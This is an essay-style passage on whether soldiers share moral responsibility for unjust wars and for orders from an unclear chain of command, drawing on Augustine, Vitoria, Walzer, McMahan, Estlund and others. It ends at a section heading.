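# Obeying orders in war: can a soldier limit moral responsibility when the chain of command is unclear?

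## Orders, authority, and the difference between means and ends

Military obedience is the duty of members of an armed force to carry out their superiors' orders. Armies enforce this duty by law, but they also tell soldiers (here including officers) to refuse certain orders, chiefly orders to commit crimes. Philosophers, lawyers and officers have argued for centuries about how much of the blame for a terrible act done under orders belongs to the soldier and how much to the people who gave the orders. One common view is that soldiers are responsible for how they fight, and their government is responsible for why they fight. This view assumes that the orders come from a government or someone acting for it, which can be hard to establish in real wars.

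In a hypothetical case, a captain radios a lieutenant and orders her to fire on a three-storey building at the edge of a town. Someone has been shooting at her platoon from that street. She has thought for months that her government should never have sent troops to this country. The captain took over the company only that morning, she has never met him, and the radio cuts out twice while he is speaking.

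She could doubt several things, which are easy to confuse. The war may be unjust. The attack may be a wrong way to fight even in a just war, for example because families are sheltering in the cellar. The captain may have no right to give her orders. Or she may have misheard, and he meant the building next door. Any of these problems can occur without the others. An officer with every right to command can still order a massacre, and an impostor may happen to give the same order a proper officer would have given.

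### The war and the fighting

Writers on the ethics of war distinguish *jus ad bellum*, the moral and legal rules on when going to war is justified, from *jus in bello*, the rules on how a war may be fought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists the usual conditions for going to war: a just cause, a legitimate authority to wage the war, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality (the war does more good than harm) and last resort. When fighting, soldiers must discriminate, intentionally attacking only military objectives and never civilians. Any harm they foresee but do not intend must be proportionate to the military advantage, and they must use the least harmful means feasible.

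These last rules depend on facts the lieutenant can at least partly check: who is in the building, what her side gains by destroying it, and whether she could take the platoon round by another street. She can check much less of the longer list from a ditch outside the town, though she may have learned some of the relevant facts from newspapers.

We can also describe this contrast as one between means and ends. Means are how soldiers use force, including whom they attack and how much care they take. Ends are the purposes for which a government undertakes a war or a mission. If the company is there to hold the town until an election, that purpose is an end, and firing on the building is a means.

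### Authority, power and the chain of command

The chain of command is the line of superiors through which authority to give orders passes from a government to a soldier. *The Soldier and Autonomy*, Visser's chapter in a US military textbook on medical ethics, describes one such chain at the American Civil War battle of Pickett's Mill on 27 May 1864. William Sherman commanded the Union forces. Under him, George Thomas led an army, Oliver Howard a corps, Thomas Wood a division, and William Hazen a brigade of 1,500 men. Howard told Hazen that his brigade would lead an attack, with other columns minutes behind. Just before it began, Hazen overheard Wood tell Howard that he would send the brigade in unsupported and see how it did. Howard agreed. Hazen attacked anyway and lost about 500 men in 45 minutes. He later blamed Howard rather than Wood, because Howard was senior and had consented. Although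 it was clear who was in command, Hazen had reason to doubt that the order he had received was the one his superiors meant.

In the United States, the chain of command is also written into an officer's commission, the document by which the President appoints the officer. In it, according to NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, the President grants the officer executive authority, tells subordinates to obey, and tells the officer to follow the President and other superiors who act in accordance with the law. The officer's duty to obey therefore depends on whether the superior acts lawfully. Montrose (2013), in *Unjust War and a Soldier's Moral Dilemma*, finds the same requirement in the law of war, under which a lawful order must come from a commander with legal authority to issue it and must not command an illegal act.

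Authority of this kind is the right to give binding orders, whereas power is the ability to make people comply. Gunmen at a roadblock have power over drivers but ordinarily no authority over them. Authority without power is rarer. Ya'ari (1988), in *Military Responsibility*, describes an Israeli patrol boat that sank in the Gulf of Suez one night in autumn 1970, after an accident set off its ammunition. Its commander, badly wounded and treading water, ordered the least injured of his crew to swim for shore and get help. The man refused to leave. On the view that Ya'ari sets out, the commander still had his legal authority, since he was conscious and talking sensibly, but he could no longer enforce it. He instead persuaded the sailor to go by assuring him that he could look after the other wounded man until morning, and the sailor was the only one who survived.

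The phrase "legitimate authority" has two uses that can be confused. In the conditions for going to war, it concerns who may wage a war at all, usually a state. In the lieutenant's case, it concerns who may give her orders. The two are connected, because a captain's right to command her comes from a government, but either can exist without the other. A captain may be validly appointed by a government that had no right to start the war, or may give orders to someone else's platoon while serving a government that has every right to defend itself.

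The dispute over where a government's own right to command comes from is much older. Montrose borrows an answer from the sociologist Max Weber, who held that legitimacy arises when most citizens are willing to submit to an order. If Weber is right, a government could gradually lose its authority as people stopped accepting it, even while all its officers still held valid papers.

### Wrongdoing, blame and the feeling of responsibility

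Justifying an act means showing that it was not wrong, while excusing it means admitting that it was wrong but arguing that the person deserves less blame, or none. If gunmen hold the building and nobody else is inside, the lieutenant's attack may be justified. If the attack kills a family, but the captain had assured her that only gunmen were inside and she had no way of checking, many people would say that she did something wrong but has a good excuse.

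Visser applies the distinction to whole wars. If a war is morally unjustified, she argues, then a soldier's killing in it is morally equivalent to murder, even though it breaks no law. Yet the soldier may not be blameworthy, because most soldiers have far too little information to judge the war. Two people can therefore agree that a soldier deserves no punishment and still disagree about whether he did anything wrong. Arguments about obedience often go wrong here, with one side defending the soldier's innocence and the other attacking the act.

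Being responsible is also different from feeling responsible. When someone asked the sailor in hospital to explain himself, he answered only that it had been his responsibility. Ya'ari thinks he must have meant an ethical responsibility to the two wounded men, rather than a legal one, which would have required him to obey at once, or a professional one in the sense of the field manuals. The sailor may have been right that he had this responsibility, but the strength of his feeling does not settle it, just as feeling nothing after an atrocity does not free a soldier from blame. Psychologists can measure how strongly people feel that what they do under orders is their own action, but that feeling does not determine whether they are to blame.

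### The traditional division, and why armies want it

The idea that soldiers answer for means and the state for ends is old. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, a common soldier named Bates reasons on the eve of battle that if the King's cause is wrong, obedience to the King clears his men of the crime. The philosopher Pauline Shanks Kaurin quotes the scene in The Strategy Bridge's *Beyond the Band of Brothers* and calls the modern version the Separation Thesis, under which political leaders make the moral judgments about going to war and soldiers make those about conduct in war. The philosopher Michael Walzer defends a form of this view, and Jeff McMahan rejects it. Many officers still work by it. Demmon (2026), in *The Chaplain as Faithful Steward of The Army Ethic*, tells a US Army audience that the professional officer does not question the "what" of policy and concentrates on the "how".

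Visser gives several practical reasons for wanting soldiers to obey. Much of what happens in war leaves no time for discussion. Soldiers need to have the habit of obedience before they reach combat, so armies demand it in peacetime too. Units fight better, and their members are safer, when each can rely on the others to do their jobs. And the person who receives an order usually knows less than the person who gave it. Her example is Eugene Sledge, a young US Marine in the Second World War, whose superiors had him wash out oil drums on a hot day. He and his friends decided that the job was pointless and did it badly. Months later, at the front, he had to drink water from those drums.

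This does not show that soldiers should obey every order, and Visser holds that they should refuse immoral ones. The strength of these reasons also depends on the situation. Speed matters a great deal in an ambush but hardly at all when a staff officer has a week to plan. The argument that subordinates lack information is weaker when they know more than their superiors, as the lieutenant might if she has watched children go into the building.

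The American political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic general statement of the soldier's duty to obey in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He wrote that for the military profession to do its work, each level must be able to command "the instantaneous and loyal obedience of subordinate levels" (quoted in the Boston Review). When a soldier receives a legal order from an authorized superior, he "does not substitute his own views; he obeys instantly" (quoted in Milburn, *Breaking Ranks*, 2010). Huntington therefore demands instant obedience only when the order is legal and the superior is authorized.

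The demand rests on an argument about competence. Atkinson (2015), in *The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders*, reconstructs it as two syllogisms that share the premise that the less competent should defer to the more competent. Officers know more than politicians about organized violence, one of the state's means, so politicians should defer to them on military means. Politicians, whom Huntington calls statesmen, know more about the state's ends, so officers should defer to them on ends. Since means serve ends, officers rank below politicians overall.

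Huntington accepted some of the awkward consequences of his position. He held that a statesman should not decide whether battalions in combat advance or retreat, as Hitler did late in the Second World War, and that an officer may disobey a militarily absurd order of that sort. He also conceded that strategy and policy overlap considerably, for instance in the choice of a theatre of war. He left the conflict between obedience and conscience unresolved, writing, in a line that Demmon quotes, "as a soldier he owes obedience, as a man he owes disobedience". His story of a German officer, retold in *What Discord Follows* (Cohn, Margulies and Robinson, 2019), is better as an illustration than as history. The officer believed that his government was wrong but that his profession required him to obey it. Unable to live with either course, he walked into Polish machine-gun fire.

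Atkinson mainly objects that the premise about politicians is often false. Nothing guarantees that officeholders understand statecraft, and some officers understand it well. This is a fair objection to the argument from competence, but defenders of civilian control have another argument that does not require politicians to be wise. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to raise forces and authorize war, and makes the President commander in chief. On this view, which Milburn describes but disputes, elected leaders have a "right to be wrong". Officers who obeyed only the policies they thought sound would in effect be making policy.

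Both arguments assume that there is an identifiable legitimate authority. Huntington wanted an officer corps ready to serve any civilian group that "secures legitimate authority within the state", and he counted legitimate authority and a broad grasp of affairs among the things that make a statesman competent to decide. The right to be wrong also belongs to someone in particular. Neither argument covers what a lieutenant should do when two groups claim that right, or when she cannot tell whether the man on the radio speaks for either of them.

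### A limit that a soldier chooses

The division of responsibility can be something a soldier accepts as well as something an army imposes. Visser argues that people who join a volunteer force give up the right to decide which wars to fight as an explicit condition of joining, and that anyone who does not trust the government to make those decisions should not join. American enlisted soldiers swear to obey the orders of the President and of the officers above them, according to regulations and military law. Milburn points out that American officers do not swear to obey orders. They swear to support and defend the Constitution, although their commissions require them to follow orders. If the lieutenant is American, it is not obvious which commitment she would cite.

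A chosen limit on responsibility is a soldier's voluntary acceptance of a role in which others decide the ends and answer for them. Giving up the decision seems possible, since people routinely leave decisions to surgeons, pilots and parliaments. Giving up the blame for what one then helps to do is a further step, and nothing in an enlistment contract obviously removes that blame.

Choosing to limit one's responsibility also differs from pleading ignorance, although the two often occur together. Ignorance excuses only as long as it lasts. If the lieutenant learned that her government had lied about the reasons for the war, she would lose that excuse, but her promise to leave such questions to others would remain, though it might no longer limit her responsibility.

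The question is whether a soldier may leave responsibility for the ends of her actions to someone else, what that depends on, and whether she may still do so when she cannot tell who is in command or by what right. Presumably there has to be someone with the standing to take on that responsibility, though it may be enough that she reasonably believes there is. It is also possible that responsibility for the ends cannot be transferred at all.

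Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of responsibility again, this time about means. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Suppose that the building first appeared on a list produced by decision-support software, that the captain passed it on within seconds, and that neither he nor the lieutenant can say why it was there. Choosing a target is a matter of means, for which the traditional division holds the soldier responsible. Yet the reasons for this choice are as inaccessible to her as her government's reasons for the war. The software is outside the chain of command, though an officer within it may have told her to act on the software's recommendations. The traditional division was not designed to settle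 whether she can limit her responsibility for a choice of means, as soldiers have long claimed to do for ends.

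## Arguments over whether soldiers answer for the justice of a war

### From Augustine to *Henry V*

Defenders of obedience can cite Augustine (354–430), a bishop in Roman North Africa. In *The City of God*, he writes that a man who kills on delegated authority is only "the sword in the hand of him who uses it" and is not responsible for the death. But he is explaining the exceptions that God makes to the commandment against killing, such as Abraham's readiness to sacrifice his son at God's command. A king's order is a different case. Later in the book, Augustine says that no state accuses a soldier of murder for killing under lawful authority, and that a soldier who refuses faces a charge of treason, but there he is describing human law.

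In *Reply to Faustus the Manichaean*, Augustine considers a righteous man serving as a soldier under an ungodly king. The king may do wrong in giving an order while the soldier remains innocent, because the soldier's position obliges him to obey. In the Latin, Augustine is speaking of orders that the soldier knows to be compatible with God's commands or is unsure about, a condition that the usual English translation obscures. Swift (1973), in *Augustine on War and Killing*, points out that some scholars who denied Augustine's soldier any moral responsibility had left this clause out. The Latin is ambiguous, but on Swift's reading the duty to obey has limits, and a soldier is liable for what he does beyond them. That would presumably include obeying an order he knows to be against God's command.

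In the sixteenth century, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria examined the uncertain cases more closely in *The Second Relectio*, a lecture prompted by Spain's conquests in the Americas. He argues that a subject who is convinced that a war is unjust may not fight in it, even if his prince orders him to. In an unjust war the enemy are innocent, and "no one can authorize the killing of an innocent person". The subject must refuse even if he has misjudged the war, because fighting would violate his conscience.

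For Vitoria, how carefully a soldier must examine the justice of a war depends on his rank. Members of the king's council must examine its causes because they might be able to stop it, but "lesser folk" need not. Vitoria argues that a prince cannot explain every act of state to everyone, that nobody would listen to a common man's objections, and that for such people a public decision after public deliberation is normally proof enough that the war is just. But ignorance is no excuse when the signs of injustice are plain, or else it would excuse the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's orders. His point about common men going unheard is weak, because a soldier who cannot stop a war could still decline to kill in it.

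Vitoria disagreed with Adrian of Utrecht, later Pope Adrian VI, about what a subject should do when he doubts that a war is just. Adrian held that the subject must stay out of it, because by fighting he risks mortal sin. Vitoria replied that Adrian had confused doubt about the war with doubt about the duty to serve. A soldier may have the first doubt without the second, just as a lictor, the Roman official who carried out a magistrate's sentences, may doubt that a sentence is just without doubting that he must carry it out. Vitoria added that serving is the safer course, since a subject who stays at home may be betraying his state to its enemies, which is worse than fighting them despite a doubt.

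The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, writing in the next century, drew the opposite conclusion about which course is safer. In *On Doubtful Causes*, he gives a general rule, not one specific to soldiers, to take the safer side in important matters that are in doubt, which to him means abstaining from war. But he agreed with Vitoria about the clear cases. In *On just causes for war waged by those who are under the rule of another*, a chapter in Neff's edition (2013) of his work, he tells subjects to refuse if it is clear to them that the cause is unjust.

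Shakespeare's soldiers sound at first like Vitoria's lesser folk. When the disguised King says that his cause is just, one of them answers that this is more than they know, and Bates adds that it is more than they should seek to know. But Bates goes further than Vitoria when he claims that obedience "wipes the crime of it out of us". In *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006), the philosopher Jeff McMahan suggests that a man offering only an excuse would have said that the King's authority wipes away the guilt. Bates says that there is no crime, so he is claiming a justification. McMahan does not insist that Shakespeare knew the legal distinction, and one word in a play cannot prove much. Still, Vitoria's position was different. He thought that subjects on both sides might lawfully fight in good faith, but he described those on the unjust side as excused by their ignorance.

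### Walzer's equal soldiers and McMahan's objection

Bates's position resembles what philosophers now call the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight, whichever side's cause is just. McMahan thinks this view has been dominant throughout history. Ryan (2011), in *Democratic Duty and the Moral Dilemmas of Soldiers*, disagrees. He points out that medieval writers saw soldiers in an unjust war as something like criminals and their opponents as something like magistrates. The idea was implicit in chivalry, but it became explicit only with the European state system of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and Europeans often dropped it when fighting non-Europeans.

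The best-known modern defence of the view that soldiers do not answer for the justice of a war is in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides lose their right not to be attacked because they bear arms and so endanger others. He also argues against blaming them for the war. Soldiers who fight freely have in effect consented to the contest, like boxers, and if their governments force them to fight, "their war is not their crime". Finally, he thinks that without an equal right to kill there would be no rules in war. Presumably a soldier who already counted as a murderer just for taking part would have less reason to spare prisoners.

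McMahan begins his objection outside war. If a malicious stranger attacks you and you fight back, you become dangerous to him, but you do not lose your right not to be attacked. From there the objection has four steps:

1. People do not lose the right not to be killed by justifiably defending themselves or others against a wrongful attack.
2. Soldiers who resist an unjust war are doing exactly this, so they keep that right even though they are armed.
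3. Killing people who have kept it is normally wrong even in pursuit of a just goal, so an unjust goal can hardly make it permissible.
4. An order does not change this. The right belongs to the victim, and neither the soldier's government nor his role in its army can take it away.

The last step is Vitoria's principle, but McMahan applies it more widely. Vitoria thought a common soldier had to refuse to fight only if he was convinced the war was unjust or if its injustice was obvious. For McMahan, a soldier who fights for an unjust cause does wrong whatever he believes, although he may have an excuse.

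The objection also threatens the division between means and ends. The rule of proportionality weighs harm to civilians against military advantage, but Rodin (2007) observes in *The Liability of Ordinary Soldiers for Crimes of Aggression* that capturing a bridge has no value in itself. It has value only if the war is worth winning, and an unjust war offers no good to set against the civilian deaths. If that is right, the lieutenant cannot decide whether the harm to a family in the cellar would be proportionate without deciding whether her government should be fighting. The traditional rule avoids this by counting only military advantage as the benefit. Soldiers can then apply it without agreeing about the war, but they can no longer use it to judge whether the deaths are worth it.

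McMahan rejects both of Walzer's reasons for not blaming soldiers, consent and coercion. People whose country has been invaded have not consented to being killed by the invaders. Even if they had, their consent would not justify the killing, because it is generally wrong to kill a willing opponent in a duel, and an unjust war has other victims besides the soldiers who resist it. Coercion does not justify killing either. If someone threatens to shoot you unless you kill a third person, you may have an excuse, but you do not have the right to kill. McMahan does allow that two gladiators may try to kill each other if both will be executed for refusing to fight, because otherwise neither survives. But armies almost never kill everyone who refuses, and soldiers who win an unjust war may have helped to conquer a country, which a winning gladiator has not.

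Rodin responds to Walzer's fear about the rules by comparing an unjust soldier to a bank robber. A robber who shoots a guard is guilty of murder, but the law can still treat shooting an unarmed customer as worse. Likewise, for a soldier fighting an unjust war, killing civilians can still be a graver wrong than killing enemy soldiers. The comparison shows that the two sets of rules are compatible, but not that frightened or angry soldiers would keep following both.

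### The odds that a war is just

Knowing that it is wrong to fight for an unjust cause does not help a soldier who cannot tell whether hers is unjust. McMahan and Rodin both think she can learn something simply by counting.

On the standard theory, at most one side in a conflict can be just, and both can be unjust, as when two kings fight over a province that belongs to neither. If each side's part in a conflict counts as a separate war, then at most half of all wars are just, and fewer than half if even one conflict has no just side. For example, if 70 out of 100 two-sided conflicts had a just side, then 70 of the 200 sides were just, or 35%. A soldier who knew only that she was on one of these sides should think her cause was probably unjust.

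A government's assurance that its war is just should not reassure a soldier much, because governments fighting unjust wars say the same. Rodin notes that in most wars both sides have claimed to be just, and that in many wars of the twentieth century both claimed to be defending themselves. He thinks some of these claims are sincere. War is so dangerous and costly that people find it hard to fight without believing in their cause, and they often go to war because they disagree about what justice requires.

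The calculation depends on just sides not having larger armies on average, an assumption Rodin states in a footnote. If the just side had 30,000 soldiers in each of the 70 conflicts and every other side had 10,000, about 62% of all soldiers would be fighting for a just cause. Coalitions could have the same effect, since a dozen countries may join to resist one aggressor. The argument also requires that no war can be just on both sides or, in McMahan's weaker version, that such wars are rarer than wars just on neither side.

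A larger assumption is that the soldier knows nothing else. Soldiers know which country they serve, and one whose army has only ever fought off invaders should not rely on an average for all armies. More information can also make a war look less just. McMahan thinks a soldier has evidence against her cause if she is fighting in a foreign country that has invaded nobody, against residents whom the local population shelters. The lieutenant, whose platoon is under fire from a street in a foreign country, should at least ask whether this describes her war. Even if it does, her cause might still be just, for example if she is protecting one part of the population from another.

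A soldier who accepts that her war has a 35% chance of being just still has to decide whether to fight. Rodin thinks the ordinary ethics of self-defence settles the matter, because it forbids killing people without clear evidence that they are about to attack unjustly. Vitoria's rule reverses this burden of proof by letting soldiers kill unless they have clear evidence that the enemy is innocent. Vitoria would answer that refusing to fight has victims too. If only the harms counted, a 35% chance would justify fighting only if the good she would do in a just war were nearly twice the harm she would do in an unjust one. McMahan would require a higher ratio, because he thinks that killing innocent people is worse than failing to protect them, while Vitoria thought that betraying one's own state was the greater danger. The 35% figure therefore weakens Vitoria's claim that a public decision is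 proof enough for common soldiers, but it does not show that they should refuse to fight whenever they are in doubt.

An obvious worry about telling soldiers to judge for themselves is that nearly all of them will decide they are in the right. Vitoria saw this problem and denied that a prince's belief in his cause was enough to make a war just. Rodin asks what rules people would choose if they did not know which side of a war they would be on. They would refuse to give the just side extra permissions, such as a licence to kill more civilians, because soldiers who wrongly thought themselves just would use them too. But they would accept a rule that takes away the unjust side's permission to kill, since a rule that only forbids cannot be abused in this way. That seems right, although these mistaken soldiers would not think the prohibition applied to them. Rodin's rule would therefore do more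 to settle blame after a war than to restrain soldiers during it. He wants an independent court to apply it, since the victors would always find themselves just. International law currently holds leaders, but not ordinary soldiers, liable for aggression.

### Ignorance, duress and staying alive

Many people who accept McMahan's objection still do not want to blame soldiers, usually because soldiers know too little or have too little choice. McMahan accepts that both can excuse soldiers to some degree, but he thinks their belief in their cause is seldom reasonable. A belief needs more checking when more is at stake, and a soldier is deciding whether to kill strangers. He also warns against the idea that reasonable deference makes an act permissible. If it did, an uneducated boy who trusted his parents and religious leaders might be permitted to carry out a suicide bombing.

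Lichtenberg (2008), in *How to Judge Soldiers Whose Cause is Unjust*, finds this too demanding. She argues that people who missed the truth were not necessarily negligent just because a more conscientious person would have discovered it, since that person may have been exceptional. She asks how much reading and thinking a typical American recruit, given his education and the news coverage, would have had to do before the 2003 invasion of Iraq to learn that the claims about weapons of mass destruction were unfounded. The answer would vary between recruits, and she expects that some soldiers have a complete excuse, some a partial one and others none.

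Duress varies in the same way. Conscripts have more of an excuse than volunteers, and soldiers of a dictatorship have more than soldiers of a democracy. Rodin points out the awkward result that citizens of free countries, who have a free press and face milder punishments for refusal, may be most to blame when they fight in an unjust war. A volunteer may also be responsible for putting himself in a position where he would probably have to kill wrongly, much as a drunk may be responsible for getting drunk.

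Lichtenberg also argues that some soldiers on the unjust side need no excuse. She quotes the novelist Tim O'Brien, who fought in Vietnam and told his daughter that all he had wanted there was to stay alive. A mugger may not kill a victim who fights back, because the mugger created the danger. But an ordinary soldier did not start the war, and the enemy might well shoot at him even if he laid down his rifle. She concludes that he may defend himself even against people who are doing nothing wrong. This is plausible for a man caught in an ambush, but much less so for a pilot bombing a barracks at night, who is in little danger until he sets out. McMahan could add that even the man in the ambush, by surviving and holding his position, may be helping an unjust cause to win.

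The two sides are closer on punishment than one would expect. Trying hundreds of thousands of soldiers to find out who had an excuse would be impossible, and Lichtenberg quotes an earlier article in which McMahan says that punishing ordinary soldiers merely for taking part in an unjust war would be disastrous. Lichtenberg concludes that we need something like the traditional division. Her reasons are partly practical, but she also argues that if we need armies, we have to accept a degree of obedience that we would not accept elsewhere. McMahan can agree that the law should treat soldiers on both sides of a war alike and still hold that many of them have done something terribly wrong.

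### Democratic duty

Ryan develops Lichtenberg's point about obedience into a case for fighting even in a war that one knows to be unjust. He calls it the argument to democratic duty, and thinks it explains why Americans who considered the Iraq war unjust still wanted to honour the troops. The argument is that a democracy needs its army and its political institutions to protect its people and their freedom, and that democracies generally go to war for good reasons, chiefly self-defence. If soldiers refuse to fight in the occasional unjust war, they may weaken the government's ability to fight just ones, so they should fight even when the war is unjust.

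Ryan defends this with an analogy. Even a just war contains pointless battles, such as the Battle of New Orleans, which American and British troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty. Few people think soldiers may decide for themselves which battles to join. If they must fight a useless battle for the sake of a just war, perhaps they must also fight an unjust war for the sake of a just system of defence. The analogy is imperfect because the victims of a useless battle in a just war may be soldiers fighting for an unjust cause, whereas the enemy in an unjust war may have done nothing wrong.

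McMahan has two good replies to these arguments. The first concerns fairness. When a country's institutions go wrong and produce an unjust war, the consequences should fall on the people who run and benefit from those institutions, not on the foreigners they attack. The second undermines Vitoria's comparison with the lictor. A jailer may defer to a court because its impartial procedures and presumption of innocence make its verdicts more reliable than his own opinion. Governments have no such procedure for deciding on war. Ryan thinks McMahan is a little unfair to the US Constitution, which gave the decision to the legislature partly to make it slow and public, but he concedes that governments now largely ignore these constraints.

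Refusals to serve may also endanger an army less than it seems. Some Israeli soldiers refused to take part in the 1982 invasion of Lebanon, and another group refused to serve in the occupied territories twenty years later. McMahan sees no sign that either refusal made Israel less able to defend itself. But two small groups in one country are weak evidence, and Ryan points to the Vietnam war, after which the US military gave up conscription because it believed that soldiers' resistance had seriously damaged it.

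Ryan is a pacifist and does not think that the argument ultimately justifies fighting. He concludes that soldiers in a democracy can have two real duties that conflict, one to the institutions that protect everybody and one not to kill unjustly. McMahan would ease the conflict by letting soldiers refuse particular wars on grounds of conscience. Ryan would welcome that but doubts that it could work. Most of the soldiers he knew from the Vietnam War decided that it was unjust only once they were there, and no army could let people walk away in the middle of a battle. Ending the punishment for refusal would not end the conflict of duties either. The philosopher David Estlund bases the soldier's duty instead on the process by which a democracy decides whether to fight a particular war.

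Ryan also asks why soldiers who may refuse to fight in an unjust war may not start a just one without orders. McMahan thinks they generally may not, because decisions to go to war need institutional checks, although he makes exceptions for extreme cases such as the Rwandan genocide. This looks inconsistent to Ryan, because if a government's judgment deserves no deference when it orders a war, it is not obvious why it deserves any when it forbids one. McMahan can appeal again to the difference between killing and letting die, which gives soldiers a stronger reason to refuse an unjust war than to start a just one. But that explains only why refusing is more urgent, not why the government should make the final decision.

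### When doubt should give way to authority

Vitoria's approach still has defenders, such as the philosopher Edward Feser (2026), who writes in the same natural-law tradition, which reasons from human nature and the common good to what is right. In *Just war doctrine and the duties of soldiers*, he argues that governments must be morally certain that a war is just before they begin it, as a hunter must be sure that nobody is behind a bush before firing into it. Soldiers should presume that the war is just, even if they have doubts, unless its purpose is manifestly immoral. Like Visser, he points to soldiers' limited information, and he thinks that no army could function if its members could opt out of any war they thought unjust. If the soldiers' presumption is wrong, he holds the government guilty.

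Feser argues that American soldiers with doubts should have obeyed in 1991, because driving Iraq out of Kuwait was plausibly a just cause. He thinks soldiers could have refused an order to seize Greenland from Denmark, which President Trump at first declined to rule out, because the seizure would have been theft and the killing involved would have been murder. He concentrates on a war's cause because soldiers can sometimes judge it themselves, but they are badly placed to judge the war's chances of success or their leaders' intentions.

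Feser and McMahan would agree in a case like Greenland, but they disagree about what a soldier should do when the case is unclear. The hunter comparison is awkward for Feser because in a war the soldier fires into the bush. Feser therefore needs to explain why the person with the gun may rely on someone else's certainty. The practical needs of armies are one reason, but they better justify obeying a government that is usually careful than one that is not.

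Feser also expects more obedience from a doubtful soldier than Vitoria did. For Vitoria, a soldier who is convinced that a war is unjust must not fight, even if he is mistaken. Feser worries about this sort of private judgment and would have the soldier obey unless the war is plainly immoral. The lieutenant has thought for months that her government should not have sent troops. If she means only that the war is unwise, both men would tell her to obey. If she is convinced that it is unjust but the injustice is not plain, Vitoria would tell her to refuse, while Feser, it seems, would tell her to obey.

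Both men give the benefit of the doubt to a public authority that has decided on war. A soldier can rely on this presumption when she doubts her government's reasons, but not when she doubts whether an order comes from her government, because then she does not yet know whether there is any authority to defer to.

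## Arguments that an order can bind even in an unjust war

Vitoria and Feser tell a doubtful soldier to trust her government, but that advice doesn't help the lieutenant if she has read everything she could find about the war and concluded that it is unjust. Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), argues that she may still have a duty to fight. If she has that duty, her side wrongs the people she kills, but she does nothing wrong by obeying.

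Estlund limits this claim to what he calls normally binding orders, which are orders that, at least if the war were just, would come from someone with legitimate authority and would command things soldiers had to do. He offers no test of who has legitimate authority. He acknowledges but sets aside questions about how soldiers come under their commanders' authority at all, and suggests imagining volunteers who have given informed consent to their superiors' rule. His argument is therefore about a soldier who accepts her commander's right to command and objects only to the war. He does not think volunteering settles what she must do, since it obviously does not permit atrocities.

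### The jailer and the executioner

Estlund's argument begins with Jason, a jailer who watched a trial on television and saw the jury ignore evidence that clears the defendant. The trial was fair and the jurors did their honest best, but they convicted an innocent man, who now faces 20 years in prison. Jason could let him escape without anyone knowing it was deliberate. Estlund thinks Jason may, and in fact must, keep the man in jail.

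For readers who disagree, he changes the case. The man really did embezzle $1,000, but any sentence over five years would be indefensible, and the court has given him 20. Few people would say that Jason should quietly leave the door open after five years. But if Jason keeps it locked, he knowingly imprisons the man for 15 years more than the man deserves. If that is permissible, an order can sometimes permit a person to do what would otherwise seriously wrong someone else, which McMahan denies.

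Jason's duty has limits. He must not torture a prisoner whatever the court says, and he should first protest if he can. He may resign with due notice, but Estlund doubts he may resign on the spot to avoid this one order, because every replacement could do the same. A jailer who saw the crime himself and knows that someone else did it may also be an exception. Estlund thinks soldiers cannot be this certain about whether a war is just.

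He then considers Elizabeth, an executioner who knows that the condemned man is innocent and could rig the switch to fail. He argues that if capital punishment is ever just, she too must do her job. McMahan objects that nobody may execute a person they know to be innocent. Estlund replies that anyone who thinks Jason may obey but Elizabeth may not has to explain why death makes the difference, since imprisoning an innocent person for 20 years is also terrible.

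We may plausibly be willing to let Jason obey partly because a court can release and compensate a wrongly jailed man if the truth comes out. Estlund puts this aside by stipulating that nobody will ever exonerate the prisoner, but our judgment may still rest partly on the thought that he can appeal, while people killed in a war cannot.

### The process behind the order

Jason's duty to jail the defendant comes from the trial. Estlund shows this by replacing the trial with a vote on whether citizens want the defendant in prison, for any reason they like. The procedure is fair because everyone has one vote, including the defendant, but nobody is trying to find out whether he is guilty. Jason could no longer say that other people had dealt with that question, and he would have no justification for jailing anyone. Sanson, the executioner of Paris, served one regime after another and held that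 deciding who should die was the government's business. Estlund rejects this defence because many of the executions were plainly political.

An order to fight in an unjust war can bind if it results from what Estlund calls an honest mistake. The country's political process must make a real effort to go to war only when war is just, and must have some tendency to get this right. It does not have to be reliable enough to change the soldier's mind. In Estlund's view, a soldier can still believe, as Jason does, that the decision was wrong and yet have to carry it out. Estlund thinks Vitoria was too optimistic in treating a public decision as good evidence that a war is just.

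Estlund suspects that only a democracy can meet this standard. The decision can't simply be left to the wise, because reasonable people disagree about who they are. A country that holds elections could still fall short if it had severe limits on public debate, serious official deception, or a large imbalance of power in favour of people who want war. He admits that most countries have some of these faults and that he cannot say how much is too much.

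A soldier must therefore judge for herself whether her country has seriously tried to find out if the war is just. This may be easier than judging the war itself. The lieutenant can see whether her parliament held a real debate and whether newspapers printed the objections, even if she does not know what the enemy government was planning. Deception is the hardest fault for her to detect, because successful lies look like honest information.

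Even a good process has what Estlund calls a range of error, and orders outside it do not bind. An order falls outside this range if it is "not even close" to what would be just on the facts as the authority describes them, or if that description is not even close to a reasonable reading of the evidence. Estlund applies this to the Iraq war of 2003, assuming for the sake of argument that the American system met his standard. A soldier with good reason to think Iraq was no threat would still have had to fight, as long as the government's contrary view was not too unreasonable. If he believed its claims were utterly irrational or dishonest, he might have been free, or even obliged, to refuse.

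The same limits apply to how soldiers fight. If justice requires three meals a day for prisoners, an order to save supplies by giving them two is unjust, but it may still bind. Estlund thinks that orders to commit many of the abuses American personnel inflicted on Iraqi prisoners would not have bound anyone. He therefore rejects the traditional division between means and ends. A soldier can be responsible for joining a war whose justice nobody honestly examined, and she might not be responsible for a minor wrong she was ordered to commit in the fighting.

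Lefkowitz (2010), in *Legitimate Authority, Following Orders, and Wars of Questionable Justice*, argues that Estlund's theory allows individuals to assess the justice of the wars they fight and also clears combatants of responsibility for an unjust war that their state believes is permissible. The two claims are compatible because a soldier can judge a war without being entitled to act on her judgment. But on Estlund's conditions the state's belief is not enough, since a government may sincerely believe a war is permissible without having honestly examined it.

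### Orders as presumptions

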